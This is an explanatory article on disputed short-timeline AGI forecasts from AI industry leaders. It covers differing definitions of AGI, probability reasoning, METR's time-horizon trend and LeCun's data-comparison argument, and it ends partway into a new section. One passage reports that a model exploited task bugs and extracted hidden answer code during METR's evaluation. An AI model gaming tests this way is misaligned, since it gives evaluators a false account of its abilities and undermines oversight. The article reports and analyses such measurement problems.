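# Short-timeline AGI forecasts from the AI industry and why they are disputed

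## The dispute and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. There is no agreed standard for how well it must match them, or which people, so the meaning varies by speaker. Several leaders of AI companies have said that AGI could arrive within a year or two. Other researchers, including some of the field's most decorated, think this is badly wrong.

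Prominent AI researchers voiced both views in December 2025. On 11 December, Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind, repeated on the company's podcast his estimate of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 (*The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg*, 2025). On 15 December, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed talk of AGI "in a year or two" as "complete delusion" on The Information Bottleneck podcast (*EP20*, 2025). Demis Hassabis, the Nobel Prize winner who runs Google DeepMind, then wrote on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", but he was disputing LeCun's view of general intelligence and did not address the dates.

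Nobody in this exchange answered anyone else about timing. Legg spoke first, and LeCun named no one in his remark. Hassabis disputed a separate claim from the same episode, that there is no such thing as general intelligence, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. A month later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Hassabis described current systems as "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026). LeCun (2024) had put almost the same words on a slide for a talk at Harvard in March 2024. Hassabis and Legg may still agree, since Legg's bar for AGI is deliberately low and Hassabis may have had a higher one in mind, but it is hard to tell without knowing what each would accept as AGI.

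### Large language models

Much of the dispute is about large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Its developers first train it to predict text. They split an enormous body of writing into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network takes a sequence of them and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is about 2.3 if *p* was 0.1, about 0.7 if *p* was 0.5, and zero if *p* was 1. The program shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. The network learns whatever grammar and geography help it predict the text, without anyone programming them in.

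A network at this stage continues a text fluently but is not much use as an assistant, so developers train it further. People write good answers for it to imitate, or rank the answers it gives. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, such as maths problems or code that a program can check, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely next time. Developers also use synthetic data, which is text that models have produced. LeCun described roughly this recipe on The Information Bottleneck, where he listed synthetic data, thousands of hired human trainers and new tweaks to RL, and said that it would never work as a path to superintelligence. His objection therefore also covers the later stages of training, and pointing out that today's models do more than predict text would not be enough to answer it.

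Legg said on the podcast that these models are "relatively static objects" after training, meaning that they learn little from being used. He expects that to change and sees no fundamental obstacle. LeCun is now taking a different approach. *Learning Abstractions* (2026), by LeCun and Manyika, lists him as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. The company is building world models, which are learned models that predict how a situation will change, including as a result of one's own actions.

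### Probabilities and dates

A complete forecast of when AGI will arrive gives a probability, F(*t*), that it will have arrived by each date *t*. The curve F(*t*) never falls as *t* moves later, and it may never reach 1, because a forecaster may think that AGI might never come. Most public forecasts give only one point on this curve. The median forecast is the date at which F(*t*) reaches one half, meaning that the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived by then.

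With this in hand it is easy to see how far apart three similar-sounding sentences are:

- "AGI could arrive by 2027" requires only that F(2027) is above zero, or at least high enough to be worth mentioning. A person who believes 3% and a person who believes 90% can both say it honestly. If 2027 ends without AGI, neither of them was wrong.
- "AGI will arrive by 2027" puts F(2027) close to 1. The speaker is plainly mistaken if the year ends without it.
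- "There is a 50% chance of AGI by 2027" is a claim that the speaker expects to see go either way. One outcome tells us very little about whether 50% was a good number, and a fair verdict needs many forecasts by the same person or method.

Even careful people switch between these kinds of forecast. In a single conversation, Legg gave a range for minimal AGI ("could be one year, it could be five years"), offered a best guess of about two years, and confirmed his 50% probability by 2028. The Decoder reported the odds correctly in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. But its article on the LeCun quarrel said that minimal AGI "could arrive as early as 2028", which presents Legg's median date as his earliest. The same sentence also weakened the definition to agents that can handle "many" human cognitive tasks, whereas Legg asks for the kinds of thing people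 can typically do.

A probability for one date also constrains the probabilities for earlier ones. Suppose a forecaster in December 2025 gives even odds of AGI by the end of 2028, and that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the three years if it has not arrived already. The chance of getting through any one year without it is then the cube root of 0.5, or about 0.79, so the probability of arrival is roughly 21% by the end of 2026, 37% by the end of 2027 and 50% by the end of 2028. Legg did not give these figures, and his guess of about two years suggests a curve that climbs somewhat sooner. LeCun said of the same two years, "It's just not going to happen", which implies a probability near zero. The difference between 37% and near zero is substantial, but a forecaster at either figure thinks AGI will probably not arrive within two years. This comparison assumes that both probabilities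 are for the same event.

### What people are forecasting

The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has no agreed definition, partly because of how it came about. Shane Legg recalled on a podcast that he had suggested it to the researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted to write a book about the old ambition of building machines that can do many different things. Legg meant it as the name of a field of study. Neither of them knew that a 1997 paper for a conference on nanotechnology and security had already used the phrase. People online later began to ask when "AGI" would arrive, using the term for a kind of machine that no one had defined. Legg now thinks it was perhaps a mistake not to define it at the start.

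Definitions have since piled up. OpenAI has one in its charter, which dates from 2018, although the company's newer principles put less weight on AGI, as heise online reported in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list eight. Theirs is a report from RAND, an American policy research organisation, and unusually it is one that language models largely drafted and the human authors checked and revised. The targets that matter most for this dispute are these:

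| Target | Who uses it | What a system must do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | Shane Legg | The kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do |
| Full AGI | Shane Legg | Everything that human cognition can achieve, including new theories in physics or great music |
| Powerful AI | Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic | Meet a list of abilities that Amodei sets out |
| Human-level AI | Yann LeCun | Understand how the world works, remember, reason and plan; learn physical skills as quickly as people do |
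| AGI in OpenAI's charter | OpenAI | "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", with a high degree of autonomy |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Surveys of AI researchers | Do most professions as well as a typical human or, in another wording, outperform humans at every task |

The last row matters because surveys supply many of the later dates in this debate. Sarma and colleagues give both wordings of HLMI in the same report, and the two differ greatly. A machine that is as good as an average bookkeeper, an average translator and so on through most occupations meets the first definition, but it fails the second if people still do better at even one task. A survey median for "HLMI" therefore means little unless we know which definition the researchers were given.

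LeCun's entry differs from the rest. He avoids the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is specialised, and he speaks instead of human-level AI or "advanced machine intelligence". His examples are mostly physical. He writes on his slides that any 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours, any 10-year-old can clear the dinner table at the first attempt, and any house cat can plan complex actions. Legg's threshold covers only cognitive tasks, and he does not expect robots to work as plumbers even if the purely cognitive side develops quickly. OpenAI's definition falls somewhere in between because economically valuable work includes a good deal of manual work, but it covers only "most" of the total and does not specify how to count it.

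A hypothetical system might do nearly all computer-based work better than the people who do it for a living, yet often fail to recognise that the smaller-looking of two cars in a photograph is actually the bigger one, further away. Legg mentioned this sort of error as a weakness of the models of late 2025. OpenAI could reasonably call the system AGI under its charter if computer-based work makes up enough of the economy. Legg could not call it even a minimal AGI, because his test disqualifies a system that fails at any cognitive task people can typically do. A system with the all-round competence of an ordinary adult and no such gaps would be a minimal AGI under Legg's test, but it would not meet OpenAI's definition because it would not outperform people at most paid work. Since the typical person, as Legg said, is not an Einstein, it would also be far from full AGI.

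In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859, and said he had worked it out with Claude, the company's AI model. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI business, declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that there were still no cars able to drive themselves everywhere without human help, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice, as NDTV reported in *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). If the proof stands, a model that may not yet qualify as what Legg calls minimal AGI has helped do something he associates with full AGI. Some people thought LeCun's comparison was unfair. One pointed out that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training before the first lesson, and another that driverless taxis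 already carry paying passengers. Both are reasonable points about driving, but they don't resolve the difference between Musk's standard and LeCun's.

Forecasters who have the same ability in mind may also be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that made it; the system comes into wide use; and its effects appear in productivity or employment. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Historically, the delays have been long. After American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity took two to four decades to rise across the sector. Software spreads much faster than electric motors did, so the delay may well be shorter this time, but there is no good reason to assume it will be zero.

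Legg's impression is that much of the dispute is just about words. When he talks to people whose dates differ from his, he often finds that they mean something else by AGI, and in some cases that he agrees with what they expect to happen. He is drawing only on his own conversations, and Sarma and colleagues are more cautious. They accept that definitions account for much of the apparent disagreement, but report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. LeCun and Legg seem to disagree in both ways, since they differ on what counts as AGI and on what language models can become.

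### The dates that matter now

It is now December 2026, a year after the exchange. Counted from the day of LeCun's episode, the one-year forecasts that he mocked end on 15 December 2026 and the two-year forecasts end on 15 December 2027. Legg's date for minimal AGI is 2028, but he did not say whether "by 2028" means the beginning or the end of that year, a difference of a third or more of the forecast period. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which would mean between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrived in 2028.

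## The case that AGI is one or two years away

### The forecasts on record

Most of the short forecasts that reach the news come from Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. All three run companies that build the systems they make forecasts about. They are predicting different things, and some of their statements have no deadline.

Musk names dates more freely than other forecasters. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025, citing growth of at least tenfold every nine months in the hardware devoted to AI, and software breakthroughs. Other forecasts that spring were longer. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, gave AGI five years and Ben Goertzel gave it three, according to a round-up that OODA Loop reposted. The end of 2025 passed without a system like the one Musk had predicted. In *Elon Musk is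 on a prediction rampage*, Gary Marcus (2026) compares that guess with the forecast Musk made on 31 August 2026, which gives the end of 2027 for "anything digital". Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, says he offered a million-dollar bet both times and got no answer.

Musk made several other forecasts between those two. In October 2025 he gave Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, a 10% chance of becoming the first AGI, and in December he said xAI could reach AGI as early as 2026, according to Sherwood News's *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI* (2026). At Davos in January 2026 he gave the end of 2027 as the latest date, according to ForkLog's *Musk Predicts Optimus Launch and AGI Emergence by 2026* (2026).

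Musk's target also changes. In July 2026 he told The Economist that AI would do any task better than a person within five years, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Илон Маск допустил, что способности ИИ превзойдут интеллект большинства людей*. That is compatible with his August forecast if physical work takes a few years longer than digital work. It is harder to reconcile with his statement in September that AI will surpass people in every field by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest, which Jin reported in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (2026). In November Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, but El Cronista noted in *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) that he neither named the model nor offered evidence.

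Amodei has consistently forecast the arrival of what he calls "powerful AI". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) defines it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a remote worker can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. It would not need a body, and its owners could run millions of copies, which Amodei describes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House in its recommendations for a national AI plan that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027.

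Amodei's dates in 2026 are a little later. At Davos in January, he said that models would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two, as Kahn reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who shared a stage with him, said human-level AGI would take five to ten years. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that powerful AI was "likely" if the scaling laws described below hold for another year or two.

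Altman's AGI forecast is the hardest to pin down. By Kahn's account, he has said that the world is already slipping past human-level AGI towards superintelligence, which would give him little reason to forecast AGI. In early 2026 he suggested that early versions of superintelligence could emerge within a few years, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026). On 30 November he wrote that society will "soon" have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The next day he told a conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing known in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

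Some of their employees hold similar views. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, personally predicted "broadly superhuman AI" by roughly the end of 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable*. By this he meant systems at least as good as the best human expert in almost every field. He wants companies to slow their research to a quarter of its current pace.

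| Date | Speaker | Target | Wording | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Musk | AI "smarter than any one human" | "My guess", "probably" | About the end of 2025 | Marcus |
| October 2024 | Amodei | Powerful AI | "could" | 2026 at the earliest | Amodei |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Powerful AI | Expects it | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Submission to the White House |
| October 2025 | Musk | Grok 5 becomes the first AGI | 10% chance | None | Sherwood News |
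| December 2025 | Musk | xAI reaches AGI | "could" | 2026 at the earliest | Sherwood News |
| January 2026 | Musk | AI "smarter than any human" | "might", then "No later than next year" | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | ForkLog |
| January 2026 | Amodei | AI does the work of all software developers | "would", as reported | January 2027 | Kahn |
| January 2026 | Amodei | "Nobel-level" research in several fields | "would", as reported | January 2028 | Kahn |
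| Early 2026 | Altman | Early superintelligence | "could", as reported | Within a few years | MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East |
| June 2026 | Amodei | Powerful AI | "likely", if scaling laws hold | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Amodei |
| July 2026 | Musk | AI does any task better than a person | Will, as reported | July 2031 | Kommersant |
| 31 August 2026 | Musk | "anything digital" at a superhuman level | "will" | End of 2027 | Marcus |
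| September 2026 | Musk | AI surpasses people in all fields | Will, as reported | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | Jin |
| Autumn 2026 | Lin | "broadly superhuman AI" | Personal forecast | About the end of 2027 | Free Press Journal |
| 1 December 2026 | Altman | What people expect AI to do has "totally changed" | "will" | End of 2027 | Business Standard |

Only one of these forecasts comes with a probability, and it is for a single model. Amodei's 2024 forecast used the word "could", so it commits him to very little. His June forecast commits him to more, but if powerful AI has not arrived by mid-2028, he can still defend the forecast by showing that the scaling laws broke down first. Musk's statement of 31 August is the easiest to test because it uses "will" and gives a near date. It would be false if people still beat every machine at even one digital task on 1 January 2028.

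### The argument from trends

The forecasts in the table are mostly bare assertions, but there is a serious argument for them. Researchers have measured several trends that together suggest AGI is near, provided they continue a little longer. This argument does not depend on a theory of what intelligence is.

The oldest of these trends concerns computing power. Models predict text better when developers make them larger and train them on more text with more computation. The average training penalty (−ln *p* per token) falls along a smooth, predictable curve, which researchers call a scaling law. In the 2020 paper that Amodei cites for these laws, the penalty is proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the amount of computation, provided developers divide it well between model size and text. Ten times the computation therefore lowers the penalty by about 11%, and a thousand times lowers it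 by about 29%.

Models have gained a great deal of practical ability as the penalty fell, even though ten times the computation improves it by only 11%. Amodei points out that in four years they went from barely writing one coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. OpenAI takes the link between the penalty and ability seriously enough to propose safety thresholds based on perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average penalty. The company calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ, according to NDTV Profit. A model with an average penalty of 2.3 has a perplexity of about 10, which means its predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

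Amodei writes that scaling laws predict "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities", but the laws predict only how well a model will guess text. The inference from better text prediction to greater general capability rests on experience with past models. It is reasonable, but it lacks the support of the decade of regular curves that he claims for the laws.

Reinforcement learning then gave developers another way to use more computation to improve models, because a model can attempt a task millions of times if its answers can be checked automatically. This method has driven much of the recent progress in maths and coding, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an article from MIT Technology Review. It is harder to apply to tasks where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to show,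 such as choosing a new research direction.

The argument also rests on the growing length of the tasks that models can complete without help. In 2023 the best models could handle software tasks that take a person a few minutes, and by early 2026 they could handle some that take two working days. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measured this trend. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Transformer reported in *Against the METR graph*. Task length matters because a model that answers questions brilliantly but loses track of its work after an hour is still a tool that needs a person to run the project.

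AI has also begun to help build AI. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If this faster pace continues, the other trends could steepen. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away.

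Proponents argue that companies are still adding computing power, that they have a method for turning it into useful skills, that these skills now extend to work lasting days, and that the resulting systems speed up the development of the next ones. A sceptic has to explain which of these will stop, and why within the next two years rather than in ten.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Much of this case depends on METR's trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind it, which has four steps.

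1. METR collects tasks, most of them in software, that have a clear test of success. It pays people with relevant expertise to do them and records how long they take. These people are skilled but new to the particular task, so an employee who already knows the code would often be quicker.
2. The AI model attempts every task several times, working as an agent that can run commands and see the results.
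3. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate against the human time. If *t* is the time a person needs, the curve has the form: odds of success = (*h*/*t*)^*k*. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and *k* measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.
4. The 50% time horizon is *h*, the task length at which the odds are exactly one to one.

The horizon therefore measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. A model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on the kind of METR task that takes a skilled newcomer 16 hours. The model may finish such a task in one hour, and it cannot do everything that a person does in 16 hours.

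On this curve, a model's reliability falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no particular length at which it suddenly fails. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, is an example. METR first estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours and 50 minutes, the figure that opens AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's inventors. METR put its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Those two horizons give a *k* of about 0.58, so the odds of success drop by a third each time the length of a task doubles. The odds are four to one at 27 minutes and about 2.7 to one, or a 73% chance, at 54 minutes.

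METR revised its tasks in January 2026, in an update called *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the figure for Opus 4.5 rose to 5 hours and 20 minutes although the model had not changed. In March METR corrected its statistics, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The table gives the January figures for the first four models and METR's later figures for the other two.

| Model | Released or evaluated | 50% time horizon |
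|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The horizon's estimated doubling time depends on the trend line's start date. METR's original paper found a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. The January 2026 update gave 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are around four months, and Newsroom America gives the same figure for the plot that METR replaced in November 2026. The table above gives a figure close to these. The horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours in 36 months, a factor of about 274, or 8.1 doublings,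 so it doubled about every four and a half months.

### From two days of work to a month

If the horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *T* months, it reaches a target *H* after *T* × log₂(*H*/*H*₀) months. A working month is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. To reach that from 16 hours in mid-March 2026, the horizon must grow 10.4-fold, which takes about 3.4 doublings.

The last column below does the same for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. This assumes that the 50% horizon stays almost 11 times as long as the 80% horizon, as it was for Claude Opus 4.5, which adds 3.4 doublings.

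| Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50% success | Month-long tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | About May 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 7 months | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |

Even at the slowest pace, AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks within about fifteen months. This is why the graph alarms people, and why "a year or two" is not a silly forecast for some important milestone. Mistakes about the starting point change the date fairly little. If the true horizon in March 2026 was 8 hours or 32 hours, every date moves by only one doubling time. An error in the doubling time matters more, because it affects every doubling in the calculation.

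There are reasons to expect the pace to slow down and others to expect it to speed up. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Companies could multiply the computing power they spent on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their total. Once it makes up a sizeable share, it can grow only about as fast as the total does. Faster AI research, however, would tend to speed growth up. Even at the fast rate, the post says the trend suggests a median of about three years to AGI, which is longer than most of the deadlines in the table of forecasts.

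### Where the measurement runs out

The 16 hours at the start of this calculation is itself doubtful. METR says that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. It finds the 50% point by fitting a curve to where successes give way to failures, so it needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. When a model solves nearly every task, the data no longer determine where that point lies. "At least 16 hours" means that METR could not say how far the horizon went, and the true value may well have been higher. This problem gives the critics little support, since it hides fast progress as easily as slow progress.

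Cheating by models makes their time horizons even harder to measure. When METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how METR counted runs in which the model exploited a bug or broke the rules of the task. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. Counting these runs as failures may make the horizon too short, because the model might have solved the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes would credit the model with work it did not do.

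METR has since widened its tests. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) used five difficult tasks aimed at AI research, including a contest to train a small language model cheaply and a set of conceptual arguments to judge. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, but the human times for these are estimates, according to Newsroom America. Paying enough experts to spend weeks on each task would be slow and expensive, but using estimates means the top of the graph now depends partly on someone's judgment of how long a job would take.

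The update found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, so the trend has not obviously broken. It also found weaknesses that the old graph could not show. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

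### Half the time is not good enough

An employee who finished only half of their month-long projects, and couldn't tell in advance which half, would soon lose their job. For many purposes, the 80% horizon is closer to what employers need, and some work requires 99%. If a model had a 50% horizon of a month and its curve had the same shape as Opus 4.5's, its 80% horizon would be only about two working days.

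Supporters of short timelines can reasonably reply that lower reliability delays AGI without capping progress towards it, because the UK AI Security Institute found that the 80% horizon was also doubling about every four months. A 50% success rate is also very useful when results are easy to check. If a program can test each result, a company can run ten attempts and keep one that works. This helps with code that has a full set of tests, but hardly at all with a business plan or a research proposal, because an expert would have to read all ten.

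Data from inside the companies point to a larger gap. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported how often its agents completed real research tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents still failed at most tasks that would take a person half a day, when METR's graph had already passed two days. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses these data and similar data from Google to argue that METR's graph badly overstates what AI can do in practice. He says METR's tasks have to be clean enough for a program to mark, while real work is messier. He adds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

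Fitting a curve like METR's to OpenAI's figures gives rough estimates, assuming the typical task in each group takes about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, respectively. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon barely moves, from about 13 to about 16 minutes. These estimates are uncertain, especially for the 80% horizon, because they come from just two groups of tasks and extend the curve well beyond them. On these estimates, Naam appears to be right about the level and about reliable work, but the 50% horizon appears to be growing almost as fast on real tasks as on METR's.

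If so, the real-world horizon is between one and two years behind the graph, where models passed 2 hours 15 minutes between February and August 2025. Reaching 167 hours from there would take about 6.2 doublings. At five months each, that is about 31 months from October 2026, or the spring of 2029. This would still be very fast for most technologies, but it is well outside the one or two years that Musk and Amodei have in mind. Faster AI research could bring the date forward, and AI will reach 167 hours sooner in some kinds of work than in others. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models to users.

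### A month of software is not AGI

If the trend holds and a model completes half of METR's month-long tasks in May 2027, it would be an extraordinary programmer. That result alone would not show that it met any of the forecasters' definitions, which also require other abilities. Amodei's definition requires Nobel-level ability across most fields, Musk's August forecast covers everything digital, and Legg's definition covers the cognitive tasks that people can typically do.

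In March 2025, METR wrote that models could not reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that it was unclear what rapid progress on its tasks meant for the real world. METR's newsletter summary of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggested that agents struggled more with stringing many actions together than with the knowledge or skill each step needs. If that is right, models that can complete longer software tasks should also do better at long jobs elsewhere. For example, an assistant who can keep a month-long software project in order has many of the skills needed to organise an office move. But an assistant must also guess what the boss would want, and a program cannot grade those guesses.

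Any graph of this kind is also hard to extrapolate to AGI because, as Gregory Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*, no measure of AI ability has an even scale. On an even scale, each extra unit means the same amount of change, as each degree does on a thermometer. Going from a one-hour horizon to two hours might take a large gain in ability, and going from 100 hours to 200 a small one, or the reverse. A straight line on METR's graph therefore does not show that ability itself is growing exponentially, nor does a flat benchmark show that AI has stopped improving. The problem matters less for the narrower forecast that models will soon complete month-long software tasks, because that forecast is about the length of tasks.

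The case for AGI in one or two years thus depends on progress on tasks a program can check carrying over to work that only a person can judge, which the graph alone cannot show. This may happen, since models trained heavily on code and maths could become better at planning and self-correction in general, and companies have a strong incentive to find ways of grading other work. But the carry-over was weak in the November tests of judgment, which are the most direct evidence so far. For Amodei's forecast of June 2026 to come true, it would have to become strong within about eighteen months.

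## LeCun's case that such forecasts are a delusion

### What he said, and about whom

In December 2025, LeCun said that people "bloviating about AGI in a year or two" were "completely deluded", according to the episode's transcript. The Decoder quoted him as saying "completely delusional". LeCun had just described Moravec's paradox, the puzzle that computers mastered chess and calculus decades ago, though people find both hard, while no robot can yet do what any cat can. He argued that the real world is far more complicated than text, and that cutting it up into tokens for a language model won't work.

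LeCun was attacking a date and a method, but he thinks human-level AI is possible. In his conversation with Manyika, he said there was "no question in my mind" that machines will one day match people in every domain.

LeCun used almost the same word about Dario Amodei ten months later. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him calling Amodei "completely deluded" straight after a comment on Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with ties to effective altruism, a philosophical movement that pays a great deal of attention to the dangers of AI. Amodei denies being an adherent. On 12 October LeCun also rejected the call by Amodei and others to slow AI development, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Neither comment was about when AGI will arrive, but LeCun did address Amodei's forecast on the Big Technology Podcast,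 where he called the idea of a "country of genius in a data center" "complete BS".

### The child and the library

LeCun's best-known argument compares the text that trains a language model with what a small child sees. On the December podcast he put the text at about 10^14 bytes, or 100 terabytes. He said a four-year-old has seen about as much, the equivalent of some 15,000 hours of video at 2 megabytes a second. The arithmetic is right, since 15,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes is 1.08 × 10^14 bytes. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

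LeCun's comparison was very different in March 2024, when he gave the child a lead of fifty to one, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* that he repeated the newer version in November 2026.

| | Training text | Flow through the optic nerve | What the child has seen | Child's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
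| March 2024 | 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes, or 2 × 10^13 bytes | 20 MB a second for 16,000 hours | About 10^15 bytes | 50 to 1 |
| December 2025 | About 10^14 bytes | 2 MB a second for 15,000 hours | About 10^14 bytes | None |
| November 2026 | 20 to 30 trillion tokens at 3 bytes, or about 10^14 bytes | 2 MB a second for 16,000 hours | About 10^14 bytes | None |

Larger training sets explain only a small part of this change. The number of tokens has at most tripled, and counting three bytes per token instead of two increases the total by another 50 percent. The remaining factor of ten comes from LeCun's lower figure for the optic nerve. The Decoder's report on a debate in late 2025 mixes the two versions, giving 20 megabytes a second and a total of 10^14 bytes. At that rate a child would reach the total after about 1,400 waking hours, or roughly four months.

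LeCun could say that language models were starved of data when the ratio was fifty to one in the child's favour, but he can't at parity. He can still say that the child learns things from its 10^14 bytes that the model doesn't learn from the same amount: how objects fall, what stays upright, and (by 18 months) what other people are trying to do. This is a serious point about learning, but models also learn things that children don't, since no four-year-old can write software. A count of bytes is also a poor measure of knowledge, because neighbouring frames of video are nearly identical and most of what passes through the eye repeats what came a moment earlier.

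Fridman raised a related objection in 2024. He said that language is already compressed and that a good deal of physics is implicit in it. If he knocked a cup over, people would joke about it, and a model could work out from a trillion such jokes that cups fall and mugs break. LeCun replied that people don't bother to communicate what everyone knows, so most of what babies learn is "just not present in text". LeCun is probably right about some skills, such as how hard to grip an egg. For facts about falling and breaking, Fridman's guess seems at least as good as LeCun's, though neither offered evidence.

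People who are blind from birth are a harder case for the argument, because they receive nothing through the optic nerve and still grow up with ordinary human intelligence. LeCun has a partial answer, since he says touch carries about as much data as vision and hearing a little less. That leaves him with the broader claim that intelligence needs grounding in some reality outside language. But he told Fridman that this reality could be simulated. An AI agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again is also in contact with something outside language, though a computer is a much poorer environment than the physical world.

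LeCun's own favourite example also shows that the quantity of data can't be the main problem. When he taunted Musk about driverless cars, he said Musk has "billions of hours of training data", NDTV reported. A billion hours is more than 60,000 times what the four-year-old has seen. If that much video isn't enough, the systems need a better way to learn from it, which is what LeCun believes, and his comparison of bytes adds little to that belief.

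### Errors that build up

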